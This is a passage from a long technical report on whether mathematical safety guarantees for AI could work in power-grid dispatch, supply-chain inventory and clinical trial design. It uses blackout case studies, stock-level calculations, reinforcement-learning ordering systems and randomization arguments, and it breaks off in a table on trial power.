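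Oxford University Innovation, which licenses the university's inventions, offers a technology that matches the data-centre work. It estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre using it could earn an extra £17 million a year in Great Britain, or €54 million in Germany, while slowing its computing by only 0.08%.

None of these figures separates the value of a proof from the value of AI. A proof adds value if operators would refuse to use the AI system without it, and the evidence on whether they would is mixed. PSAL Oxford sees the lack of guarantees as the obstacle for controllers that act on their own. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* also argues that "probably safe" is not good enough for a grid. Yet operators have begun to use AI in other ways. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools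 in a grid control room, which suggests plans for relieving overloaded lines and lets human operators choose among them. NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system, is working with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab, to improve the instructions its control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. NESO expects lower balancing costs, and the programme includes a verification and validation project with the Smith Institute. If human supervision and conventional checks can capture most of the savings, a mathematical guarantee will add value mainly for decisions that are too fast or too numerous for people to review.

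## Blackouts in which the grid model was wrong

Any proof that a dispatch schedule is safe assumes that the grid model is accurate. The physics in these models is old and very reliable, but several large disturbances went quite differently from what the models predicted.

Operators allow for surprises with a planning rule called N-1. A grid with N elements, such as lines, transformers and generators, must stay within its limits after the loss of any one of them. The rule works like a certificate that no single failure will take the grid from a state operators accept to an unacceptable one. It depends on a model, because someone has to calculate what the remaining elements will do.

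### A stable simulation of an unstable grid

On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four islands and 7.49 million customers lost power. At the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the Pacific Northwest's transmission network, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) reconstructed the event in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*.

The lines to California were heavily loaded on a hot Saturday. At 15:42:37 a major line sagged too close to a tree and shut down. Five minutes later two smaller lines beside it failed, and faulty protection equipment began to disconnect the thirteen generators at the McNary power station one after another. The power flowing between north and south started to swing about once every four seconds. The swings grew until the main lines to California disconnected, 75 seconds after the first McNary generator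 did.

Kosterev and colleagues fed the same failures into the standard model that utilities used for planning and operation, and the simulated grid stayed stable. Damping is positive if the grid's swings shrink and negative if they grow. In a discussion printed with the paper, Morison, Yirga and Kundur of Powertech Labs put the standard model's damping at 8.1%, which makes each swing about 40% smaller than the last. Recordings from just before the break-up show −7.62%, which makes each swing about 60% larger.

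The researchers needed five corrections to reproduce the blackout, none of them to the underlying physics. The standard model treated the direct-current line to Los Angeles as a simple link with two terminals, but the real line had four, and its controls began to add to the swings as the voltage fell. The model also left out the automatic signals that made other hydro plants replace McNary's output, which loaded the weakened lines further. It wrongly had large steam plants quickly raising their output when frequency dropped, and it omitted the voltage controls at plants on the lower Columbia River. It also represented customers' demand with a simple formula, although much of that day's demand came from motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps. With all five changes, the simulated damping before the break-up was −6.35%.

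Morison and his co-authors had reproduced the same swings without modelling any motors. Instead, they raised the share of demand in their simulation that draws constant power whatever the voltage. Kosterev and colleagues replied that there are several ways to make a simulation unstable, and that a load model fitted to one day may not fit another. Two quite different models therefore matched the recordings of one blackout, and those recordings alone were not enough to determine which model would predict the next.

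In the Powertech runs, changing the load model and adding the automatic signals moved the damping from 8.1% to about −3%. A sound overapproximation would have had to cover that whole range, which would have ruled out certifying that afternoon's flows. It would also have had to allow for a protection fault across an entire power station, since the simulated grid survived if McNary stayed connected. Operators would have had to send less power south. The paper reports that utilities reduced permitted transfers by 150 MW for the summer of 1997 because the direct-current line was poorly modelled, which gives one indication of how much transfer capacity such caution gives up. By comparison, the blackout cut off 30,390 MW of demand.

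John Hauer of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory commented that a working group had reported nearly all of these modelling faults years earlier, with the direct-current line as a possible exception. Kosterev and colleagues conceded that utilities had approved the group's recommendations but had not carried them out.

### Disconnecting at a normal voltage

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal, home to more than 50 million people. The regional centres that check operators' plans had found no N-1 violations and considered the Iberian grid secure, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025).

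Two oscillations came first, shortly after noon. Operators damped them by connecting more lines and cutting exports, as their agreed procedure required. But lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, so these steps made the voltage problem worse. From 12:32 the voltage climbed quickly. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, a transformer near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, taking 355 MW of generation with it, then another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later and 928 MW more almost immediately after that. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:24 the system had collapsed.

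The operator's planning models made two assumptions about other companies' equipment. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, acknowledges that its daily calculations always assumed that generators would meet their legal obligations. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that several large conventional plants had reached the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. The operator also expected plants to stay connected while the transmission voltage was within limits. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts (kV), but the Granada transformer disconnected at 417.9 kV. Red Eléctrica infers that the voltage was too high on the plant's own side of the transformer, probably because the transformer had not adjusted quickly enough.

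Spanish rules added to the instability by making wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. In the last minute, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) that this cut removed about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) of absorption, and the loss of the Granada transformer removed another 165. According to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, the operator had already identified the weakness and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

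In *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), Red Eléctrica counts the failures up to N-12, far more than the N-1 standard requires a grid to survive. The count is misleading because the failures were not independent. The voltage rise caused by the earlier disconnections led to most of the later ones. Red Eléctrica also has an interest in how the blackout is explained. Bialek notes in *Iberian blackout* (2026) that the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against both the operator and power companies in April 2026.

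Albustami and Taha show what a more cautious model might look like. For each possible event, such as a plant disconnecting, their method calculates the voltage at every protective relay during the seconds in which that relay could act. If a relay's setting is unknown, the method uses bounds, and if the bounds are too wide, it returns no verdict instead of "safe". It then searches for the cheapest fast action that would keep every relay below its threshold. In tests on four benchmark grids and a 2,000-bus grid built to imitate the Iberian cascade, no plant that the method declared safe then disconnected within the relay's time window. This is encouraging, but they designed the method after the Iberian blackout and tested it only in simulation. It also covers only cascades caused by high voltage, so it would not have applied to the 1996 blackout.

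Suppose planners had assumed that any plant might disconnect above 417 kV. The Granada failure raised the nearby voltage by about 6 kV, so the grid would have to stay below roughly 411 kV to survive one such loss without causing a second. That is 24 kV under the Spanish limit but above the usual 400 kV, so the grid could still operate. The operator would need more equipment ready to absorb reactive power throughout the day. However, the 417 kV figure comes from hindsight, and setting a sound bound would require knowing every plant's settings.

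### Data centres that leave together

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. Automatic attempts to reconnect the line, three from each end as designed, caused six voltage drops within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid's protection worked correctly, but nearby data centres moved about 1,500 MW of demand to their backup supplies. Grid operators had not anticipated this, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by NERC, the organisation that sets reliability standards for North America.

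Most of the lost load came from data centres that switch to backup power after three voltage drops within a minute and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. The third drop came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load left the grid at once and did not return for hours. Reconnecting a line automatically and protecting computers from repeated disturbances are both sensible, but nobody had coordinated the two. The consequences were mild. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitors.

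The same thing happened on a larger scale on 22 July 2026. A single line fault in northern Virginia led data centres to disconnect 2,970 MW, according to PJM, which operates the grid there. The loss raised the voltage, which led others to disconnect another 1,099 MW. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, the largest such event it has recorded. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes without serious harm.

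Planners have since begun to use something close to a sound overapproximation. When planners in Texas don't know a data centre's settings, the grid operator ERCOT tells them to assume that it disconnects and stays off if the voltage drops below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, according to Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. In 2024 the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for at least 42 milliseconds, so the assumption would have covered that loss. It could have failed to cover the second wave in 2026, which was a response to high voltage, because an assumption that is very pessimistic about low voltage can still be unsound for other disturbances.

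Savalia calls the assumption penalising, but data centre owners can avoid it by documenting what their equipment actually does. The conservative assumption burdens the people who have the missing information, so they have a reason to provide it.

### Old equations, new equipment

Physics does not determine every number in a grid's equations. People choose the threshold and delay of each relay, and a controller may switch between modes. An error of 2 kV in a calculated voltage is only 0.5%, but if a relay's threshold lies between the calculated and actual voltages, the model shows a power station as connected when the relay has disconnected it. In the notation for sound models, M(x) then leaves out a state that belongs to F(x), even if the equations are exactly right.

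Huang, Yang and Kosterev (2008) attribute the mismatch between models of grid dynamics and real behaviour to wrong parameters and configurations. Engineers can test generators, but demand is harder to model because it consists of millions of devices whose use changes with the weather and the hour. In a 2013 presentation to NASPI, a group that works on precise grid measurements, Kosterev said that engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events, but that these models predict future responses "only in principle, and not in detail".

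Inverters weaken what used to be the strongest part of a grid model, its account of how generators respond to disturbances. A conventional generator is a heavy rotating machine, and much of its response follows from its mass and magnetism. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, whose response depends on software. Bialek sums up the change as "Physics never fails but software can". He attributes the first Spanish oscillation to malfunctioning controls at a single solar plant, though Red Eléctrica names those controls only as the probable source. Bialek also warns that engineers still don't understand many interactions between inverters.

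American operators had already seen a simpler version of this problem, in which wind and solar plants disconnected during minor disturbances because of how their owners had set the inverters. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Small installations are even harder to model. About ten minutes before the Iberian blackout, Red Eléctrica saw demand rise by about 845 MW. It attributed nearly 700 MW of the rise to small generators, including rooftop solar, that had stopped producing and that it could not observe directly.

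Errors add up when equipment is identical. Suppose each of forty data centres draws 50 MW and has a 1% chance of disconnecting during a given fault. If they disconnect independently, the average loss is 20 MW and a total loss is practically impossible. If all forty have the same settings and see the same voltage, the average is still 20 MW, but the chance of losing 2,000 MW at once is 1%. N-1 treats them as forty separate elements. Savalia reports that companies have copied their designs from campus to campus, so the second case is more realistic.

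### The margins that operators already keep

Grid engineers can fairly reply that nobody expected the models to be perfect. Operators hold reserves, plan for failures and correct their models after each event. The Virginia data centre incidents support this reply, since the grid twice absorbed a loss that its operators had not foreseen. UKERC adds that only one or two major outages happen worldwide each year, and that the Iberian conditions were difficult but should have been manageable. On that view, the engineering was sound but badly applied.

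Before the blackout, Spain had enough reserve power to replace 2 GW, the output of two nuclear units, according to EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry. The plants that disconnected had been producing more than 2.5 GW, so the shortfall was not enormous. But the voltage was too high, and reserve power does little to lower it. ENTSO-E's panel also concluded that Spain would have lost its connection to the rest of Europe even with much more inertia, the stored energy of rotating machines that slows changes in frequency.

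Operators also need time to re-establish N-1 security after each change. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, notes that control rooms typically repeat the N-1 calculation every five or ten minutes. Spanish operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. A grid that is secure at one calculation can therefore become insecure well before the next.

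Correcting models after an event works. After the 1996 blackout, western power plants had to run performance tests, with updates every five years, and engineers used the results to validate their models, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). Bonneville also built several safeguards that the corrected simulation had shown to be useful. But equipment can change faster than the tests. In January 2026, NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) examined the same kind of disconnection among cryptocurrency mines, and in March PJM (2026) still listed the behaviour of such constant-power devices as something engineers must add to their models of events.

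### How much warning a monitor could give

A runtime monitor would have had very different amounts of time in the three older events. The last two columns give the time until the lines to California disconnected in 1996, until Spain's point of no return in 2025, and until the 1,260 MW left the grid in 2024. The table puts Spain's point of no return at 12:33:18, the time the panel's coordinator gave in ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*.

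| Event | Early sign | Time left after the sign | Time left after the first large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1996 | Weak damping after a line failed at 14:52 | 56 minutes | 75 seconds |
| April 2025 | Transformers disconnect at a permitted voltage, by 11:09 | 84 minutes | 21 seconds |
| July 2024 | First voltage drop | 16 seconds | None |

The warning sign in 1996 was a drop in measured damping, which Hauer's figures put at 8.4% that morning and 3.7% after the 14:52 failure. He proposed monitoring such measurements as a precaution against errors in the calculated limits. The 56 minutes after that failure would have been enough time to reduce the flow of power to California.

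In Spain, a monitor that only watched the transmission voltage would not have raised an alarm, because the voltage was still within limits when the first plants disconnected. A useful monitor would have tested the assumption that equipment stays connected at permitted voltages. That assumption failed between 11:04 and 11:09, when transformers belonging to the railway company disconnected at two substations. Red Eléctrica's report calls this a possible prelude to the blackout, although it also finds no sign before noon that could have predicted it. This small incident alone might not be enough to justify changing how a country runs its grid, but EPRI's review found that high voltage had often disconnected generators and customers in Spain before.

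An alarm at 11:09 would have helped only if operators could respond quickly enough. The additional gas plant they requested after the oscillations needed 90 minutes to start, so even if they had requested it at 11:09, it would have been ready at 12:39, a few minutes after the collapse. Shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, were a better option. Only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators could not connect the rest in time because they had to switch them by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. The panel recommends automating the reactors.

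Spain had an automatic backup that cut off customers when frequency fell. It worked as designed but made the problem worse, because disconnecting demand raises the voltage. Its designers had prepared for a shortage of power, so the backup, like the plans it was meant to protect, did not account for high voltage.

A control-room monitor could not have helped with the data centres, because the response has to be in the equipment's settings before the fault occurs. Regulators have started to require this. Power Magazine reports that NERC issued an alert in May 2026 asking planners to collect data centres' protection settings, and that Texas introduced rules in August for staying connected through voltage drops. On 16 July, six days before the largest event so far, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to propose enforceable standards by the end of the year. The first set will not include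 minimum requirements for staying connected. PJM expects those in 2027.

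## Inventory and supply chains

The basic equation for a warehouse is simpler than any for a power grid. Tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus deliveries minus sales. This is exact apart from theft and miscounting, but nobody knows tomorrow's sales. Grid models failed mostly because their predictions of how equipment would behave were wrong, whereas most of the uncertainty in a supply chain is about people: what customers will buy, whether suppliers will deliver and how governments will affect trade.

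Ammann, Dalrymple and Dei Vilkinsons all name supply chains as a promising field. Vilkinsons runs HASH, a software startup that ARIA funds to apply guaranteed safe AI to supply chains. In a notebook that the research lab Ink & Switch hosts about ARIA's programme, Vilkinsons calls supply chains "complex but structurally modelable", because factories, transport routes, stocks and orders form a network that engineers can describe precisely. Vilkinsons lists demand, delivery times, equipment failures, quality problems and disruptions as the sources of uncertainty, and these also determine whether goods are in stock.

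### Rules that hold whatever customers do

A company can best model the parts of its supply chain that it can count or measure, such as stock on hand, warehouse space, lorries, routes and the time each step takes. Even these need checking. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports that production schedules often assume standard machine speeds, yields and transport times that differ from the real ones. But a company can correct such numbers using records from its machines and lorries.

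Past demand is harder to recover, because sales records don't include customers who found the shelf empty. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) estimated this missing demand at Amazon from the number of people who viewed a product's web page while it was out of stock, but a corner shop has no similar data.

HASH models supply chains with Petri nets, diagrams that computer scientists have used since the 1960s for processes that run at the same time and share resources. Circles, called places, hold tokens that might each stand for a unit of stock or an idle tanker. Boxes, called transitions, stand for events, which can happen only if the right tokens are available. When an event happens, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in other places.

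An example in Ink & Switch's notebook models a customer's nitrogen tank that holds 54 units. The supplier orders a delivery of 12 units when the level falls to 15. A computer can list every state the model can reach, and the tank is never completely full in any of them, which proves that it can't overflow. In a second version, the supplier reorders each time the customer has used 8 units. Nitrogen also boils away, so the tank may run dry when the customer has used only 6 or 7 units since the last order. The customer then can't reach 8 units, so the supplier never sends a tanker and production stops for good. An exhaustive search finds this deadlock, but a trial with heavy users might never reveal it.

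The proof that the tank cannot overflow holds however fast the customer uses nitrogen. The simple net can't be used to prove that the tank never runs dry, because in it the customer might empty the tank before the tanker arrives. Adding times to the model shows how likely that is. If two customers share one tanker, one of them may wait about 19 hours for it (9 for the tanker to reach the other customer, 4 to return and 6 to drive out), but 16 units last only about 17 hours. Once the tokens carry continuous quantities, such as level or pressure, a computer can no longer list every state. Simulation can still estimate how often the tank runs dry, but extending the proofs to models with continuous and random behaviour is still an open problem.

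A company can therefore get firmer guarantees about its own actions than about shortages. Vilkinsons gives the example of a vaccine shipment that is getting too warm. One rule is never to deliver a batch that hasn't passed its quality assessment. If the sensors and records are right, a gatekeeper can enforce this whatever happens to demand. The same is true of treatments made from a patient's own cells, where HASH's report says that forecasting and spare stock are of little use. A Petri net with labelled tokens can express the essential requirement that each patient gets their own cells back. These rules narrow what has to be proved, much as Omohundro's permitted list did for DNA synthesis machines, but a company could satisfy them all by delivering nothing.

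### How much stock is enough

Suppose a pharmacy restocks a medicine once a week. Weekly demand has a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, and the pharmacist accepts a 5% chance of running out. (The pharmacy and its numbers are invented.) If demand follows a normal distribution, it exceeds the mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations in 5% of weeks, so the pharmacist needs:

100 + 1.645 × 20 ≈ 133 units

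The extra 33 units are the *safety stock*. The pharmacist's calculation was correct for the old demand, but if a rival medicine becomes scarce and mean demand rises to 130, the same 133 units will run out in 44% of weeks.

The pharmacist could also drop the assumption that demand is normal. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(demand ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

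For a 5% bound, k is √19, or about 4.36, so the pharmacy needs about 187 units. Its safety stock rises to 87, about 2.65 times the earlier figure. Herbert Scarf worked on stock rules of this kind in 1958, as Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues note in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026). The extra 54 units cost the pharmacy money, as caution cost the dispatcher money in the three-bus grid, but some demand distributions do require them. A medicine that sells about 95 units in nineteen weeks out of twenty and 187 in the other has the same mean and standard deviation. One clinic that occasionally buys in bulk could produce a pattern close to that.

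Cantelli's inequality still takes the mean as given. If the mean rises to 130, the bound on the risk of running out of 187 units rises from 5% to 11%. The risk would be only about 0.2% if demand were normally distributed, so the extra stock is useful even when the 5% guarantee no longer holds. But if panic buying doubles the mean to 200, 187 units would run out in about three weeks out of four. A pharmacist who wants the 5% bound to hold for every mean from 100 to 130 needs 217 units, some of which may expire, and someone must still justify the assumption that the mean won't exceed 130.

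A runtime monitor would detect the change slowly. Under the old demand, sales of 130 or more occur by chance about one week in fifteen, so a single such week proves little. Four weeks averaging 130 would be convincing, since that would happen by chance only about once in 740 four-week periods. But over those four weeks, a pharmacy with 133 units has a 90% chance of running out at least once. The tank operator in the earlier example had hours to act on clear evidence, whereas here the evidence builds up about as fast as the harm.

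A backup, such as an emergency order, also takes time. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why a supply-chain backup plan can fail when disruption strikes*, reports that BSI, the British standards body, surveyed more than 1,400 managers. Only 27% said they could act on the day of a disruption, and 44% said that slow or unclear approvals delayed decisions.

### When customers average out

Ammann allows problems that depend on people if individual choices average out over large numbers. Such averaging can work very well for stock. If a hundred pharmacies like this one share a warehouse and their demands are independent, total demand has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of only 200, because high sales at one pharmacy offset low sales at another. The warehouse then needs a safety stock of 329 units, or 3.3 per pharmacy instead of 33.

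A modest correlation removes much of that benefit. If demand at any two pharmacies has a correlation of 0.2, the safety stock rises to 15 units each, and adding more pharmacies cannot bring it below 14.7. Pooling also makes an error in the mean more dangerous, because it removes spare stock that would have absorbed the error. If mean demand rises by 5%, the risk of running out goes from 5% to 8% for a single pharmacy with 133 units, but from 5% to about 80% for the shared warehouse with 10,329 units.

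Weather often affects every shop at once. In the summer of 2026, an unexpected heatwave in Britain and the rest of Europe left clothes retailers, which plan about six months ahead, with the wrong stock, according to TechRadar's *Why retailers must replace rigid planning with micro-season agility*. By late August, shops on London's Oxford Street were down to the last of their summer sale. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure the lost sales, but it illustrates a case where including more shops and customers could not have improved the forecast, because they all had the same weather.

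### Orders that grow along the chain

A factory can face large swings in orders even when customers buy steadily. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each keep two weeks of stock at the latest rate of orders, and deliveries are instant. Customers have been buying 100 units a week and start buying 110.

When customers increase their weekly purchases by 10%, from 100 to 110, the shop has to replace the 110 and also raise its stock from 200 to 220, so it orders 130. The wholesaler sends 130 and wants to raise its own stock from 200 to 260, so it orders 190. By the same rule, the factory makes 370. The following week, the shop orders 110, the wholesaler has too much stock and orders only 70, and the factory makes nothing.

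The *bullwhip effect* occurs when orders to suppliers vary more than customer demand. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) cites a proof that a standard ordering rule always produces this effect when companies forecast with moving averages or exponential smoothing, whatever the pattern of demand. Large batches, price promotions and rationing make it worse.

The bullwhip effect also makes proofs harder. If customers may buy anything from 100 to 110 units each week, a sound model of this chain must allow for weekly orders of 80 to 130 units from the shop and 0 to 230 from the wholesaler. In a simulated four-stage semiconductor chain, *Deepbullwhip* (2026) found that the variance of orders grew 427-fold from one end to the other, which makes the swings about 21 times as large. The effect's severity differed by a factor of 155 between artificial and real demand data, so a model with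 the right structure can still give badly wrong numbers.

The ordering rules cause the amplification, however, and companies can change them. If each company in the example ordered only what it had just sold, the factory would make 110. A proof that covers several companies would require all of them to agree to such a rule and follow it in a crisis, when they are tempted to order more. *The Iran war has companies stockpiling like the Pentagon* (Occhino, 2026) reports that the Swiss packaging maker SIG built up €80 million of extra stock in the first half of 2026, and that 81% of businesses in a BSI survey were stockpiling or about to start. A supplier who sees only the orders can't easily tell stockpiling from a rise in sales.

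Long and colleagues studied the effect in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which four players run a supply chain from retailer to factory and only the retailer sees what customers buy. They replaced the players with AI agents built on language models. The best set-up cut costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students. But in repeated games with the same customer demand, the agents sometimes placed very different orders, and the differences grew along the chain and over time.

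Combining several answers from the model did not remove the problem, which came from how the agents made decisions and not just from random variation between answers. Training the agents on the costs of the whole chain helped most. A budget that no order could exceed also prevented many extreme decisions, and a gatekeeper can check such a limit with one comparison. The limit guarantees that no agent will overspend, but not that customers will get their goods.

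### Neural networks that place the orders

Retailers already use neural networks to order stock, without safety proofs. The networks learn by trial and error (*deep reinforcement learning*) in a simulation. Madeka and colleagues built their simulation at Amazon by replaying past demand, prices and costs. The Chinese retailers Alibaba and JD.com have since reported their own deployments.

| Company | Products | Measured result | Compared with |
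|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, published 2022 | 10,000 over 26 weeks | 12% less stock (±6), no detectable change in revenue | Randomly chosen control group |
| Alibaba, April 2025 | All imported and 87% of domestic products on its Tmall site | Stock held for 1 day less (imported) or 2 days less (domestic), stockouts unchanged | Simulation of the old system |
| JD.com, September 2025 | 331 snack products over 30 days | Stock held for 4.07 days less, availability up 0.47% | Similar products and the year before |

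Amazon's result is the most convincing of the three because the company assigned products at random. Alibaba's is the largest in scale. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2025 the system was managing over a million product-warehouse combinations. An earlier pilot had cut holding time by 9.5 days, but Alibaba had picked products with a lot of room for improvement. At JD.com, *ORPR* (2025) reports a cut of 5.27 days in a direct comparison with similar products, or 4.07 days after allowing for the previous year. Managers there also chose which products to include.

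*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which is independent of these projects, treats Alibaba's deployment as a real advance. It says earlier evidence came only from benchmarks, where deep reinforcement learning matched good conventional rules only after extensive tuning, but this leaves out Amazon's trial. Alibaba's financial gain looks modest for a system of this size. The company estimates that the system reduced stock by 350 million yuan and saves 13.3 million yuan (about $2 million) a year in capital costs.

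Madeka and colleagues did prove something about their method. They wanted to know how far a policy's average result on past data could differ from its true expected result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every candidate policy is at most:

R × T × √( ln(2m/δ) / 2N )

Here R is the range of possible results for one product in one week, T is the number of weeks, m is the number of candidate policies and N is the number of products. The gap shrinks as the number of products grows, because of the law of large numbers. With a million candidates and δ at 5%, it is about 1% of the largest possible difference for 80,000 products, but 30% for 100 products. The proof covers only the average, so any one product may do badly. It assumes that products are independent, which fails when a heatwave or a pandemic affects many of them together. It also assumes that the historical data represent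 the conditions in which the policy will run. The data in the simulated tests ended in August 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic.

Alibaba's researchers built a conventional rule into their network. It chooses a target, and the order is the target minus the stock already on hand or on its way:

order = max(target − stock, 0)

This speeds up training and prevents many obvious mistakes. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach at Amazon in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*. But Xie and colleagues point out that the network could in principle learn to cancel out the rule, so the formula makes sensible orders more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

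The Alibaba team also trained the network as if delivery times were fixed, although they vary in practice. The team accepts that the network may hold too little stock where delivery times are very random. In their experience, a simple model improves training enough to outweigh the loss of realism. A sound overapproximation, by contrast, has to include every possible delay, even if the orders become more expensive. Alibaba also aims to retrain the network every six weeks or so on the latest 90 days of data. This helps it follow changes in demand, but a proof about the network's weights would no longer apply after each retraining. As with grid dispatch, it would be easier to check each order than to verify the network.

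Unusual periods remain difficult. JD.com's model was too cautious in tests on a major promotion, because most of its training data came from ordinary weeks. The researchers fixed this by training it further on experts' decisions. Language models may also help, since they can use information missing from sales records. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested more than 1,000 cases, including some with sudden changes in demand and uncertain delivery times, and found that language models combined with conventional rules did better than either alone. A language model given news of a coming shortage might raise its estimate of the mean before the monitor could. But nobody can certify that estimate, so a gatekeeper would have to treat it as a suggestion.

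### SAILS

ARIA's pilot in this field, Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply-chains (SAILS), concentrated on chemicals and biological medicines because a missing medicine can harm a patient, not just reduce a retailer's sales. HASH led the pilot with computer scientists at the University of Oxford, including David Parker, who co-created PRISM, a tool for verifying systems that involve chance. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) lists the processes the team set out to model, including sizing safety stocks and handling shipments that get too warm.

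During 2025, HASH held more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply chain professionals at more than 40 companies. It also worked with Oxford to build a library of process models, generated artificial data for testing, and described six possible uses, from rerouting a shipment that is getting warm to planning factories five to ten years ahead. For long-range planning, HASH acknowledges it can only estimate probabilities under different assumptions.

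The interviews support the view that demand is the weak part of the model. Planners told HASH that they routinely correct their software by hand, for example because the pandemic still distorts its forecasts or it doesn't account for a coming tariff. Many interviewees did not want full automation in the near term and preferred to approve or change an AI system's decisions. The most consistent obstacle was getting usable data. Some data never leaves the machine that records it, and suppliers may be unwilling to share theirs.

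HASH is building a platform for integrating such data, so it has an interest in these findings, but the BSI survey gives them some independent support. Only 33% of the managers said they had complete visibility of where their suppliers were, and 54% called their approach largely reactive. A proof has to start from a known set of present states, so missing supplier data is a problem even where the process is simple.

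HASH has not published a proof about a real supply chain. Its 2025 report explains in general terms how a certificate could work and leaves technical feasibility to be tested in pilots planned for 2026. In May 2026, HASH said it was working with companies on such applications and looking for more partners, although ARIA had by then shifted the programme's focus towards general tools for modelling and formal verification. HASH said it hoped its platform would provide probabilistic proofs of safety. The proofs available so far concern the logic of small examples like the nitrogen tank.

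HASH has favoured pilots for decisions that have clear logic and need little new hardware. That is a sensible way to start, but it postpones the hardest cases, such as deciding which hospitals get a medicine first when it runs short. HASH found that such decisions rely on experience that planners seldom write down, and that past examples are scarce.

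## Clinical trial design

Researchers test new drugs in clinical trials because nobody can reliably predict from biology alone whether a drug will work. ARIA lists clinical trials among its candidate areas even though human biology doesn't meet its condition that a domain be "known in principle". The choice still makes some sense because a trial's main guarantee comes from random assignment, which the designers control, rather than from a model of the body.

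### A guarantee that needs no biology

Suppose eight patients join a trial of a painkiller, and a computer picks four of them at random to receive it. (This and the other worked examples below are invented.) The other four get a placebo, an inactive pill. Afterwards the researchers rank all eight patients by how much pain they have. They will declare that the drug works only if the four who took it are the four with the least pain.

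If the drug does nothing, each patient would have had the same pain on either pill, so the same four people would have had the least pain however the pills were assigned. The computer was equally likely to pick any of the 70 possible groups of four from the eight patients to get the drug, so the chance that it picked those four and produced a false success is 1 in 70, or 1.4%.

This calculation doesn't depend on how pain works, how the patients differ or what else they are taking. In the notation for sound models, M(x) includes every possible biology. The proof requires only that the assignment was random and that nobody chose the test after seeing the results, and the designers can ensure both.

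The *false positive rate* is the probability that a trial finds an effect when the drug has none. Researchers usually set it at 5%, split equally between wrongly finding a benefit and wrongly finding harm. Conventional trials almost always limit the chance of wrongly finding a benefit to 2.5%, according to *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration. In large trials, statisticians use standard formulas instead of counting assignments, and the formulas become more accurate as the trial grows.

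*Power* is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size when the drug has it. Designers usually aim for 80% or 90%. Unlike the false positive rate, power depends on biology, because an effect is harder to detect when patients vary a lot. Conservative trials therefore need more patients. A method that assumes nothing about the disease has to average out all the differences between people, which can take hundreds of patients.

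### Predictions that make a trial smaller

Some of those differences are predictable. In a trial of an Alzheimer's drug, patients who start with worse memory may decline faster, and by chance one group may contain more of them. *Covariate adjustment* corrects for this by using information researchers collected before random assignment, such as age or an initial memory score.

An AI model can combine all of that information into one number. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, proposed training a model on patients from the control groups of earlier trials. For each patient in a new trial, the model predicts how that patient would fare without the drug. This prediction is the *prognostic score*, and the analysts add it to an ordinary regression. In its simplest form, that is:

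outcome = constant + effect × treatment + slope × score + unexplained variation

The treatment variable is 1 for patients who receive the drug and 0 for the rest. The regression estimates the score's slope from the new trial's data. If the score predicts well, it accounts for some of the variation between patients, which makes the drug's effect easier to detect. The slope for a worthless score comes out near zero, so including it barely changes the result.

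Let r be the correlation between the score and the actual outcome. The score then removes a share r² of the variance. Since the precision of a trial depends on the unexplained variance divided by the number of patients, the number it needs falls in the same proportion:

patients needed = original number × (1 − r²)

If a trial needs 400 patients for 80% power and r is 0.5, the factor is 0.75 and 300 patients are enough. If the designers recruit 300 and the score turns out to be useless, the power is only about 68%.

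| Patients | True correlation | Power | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 80% | 5% |
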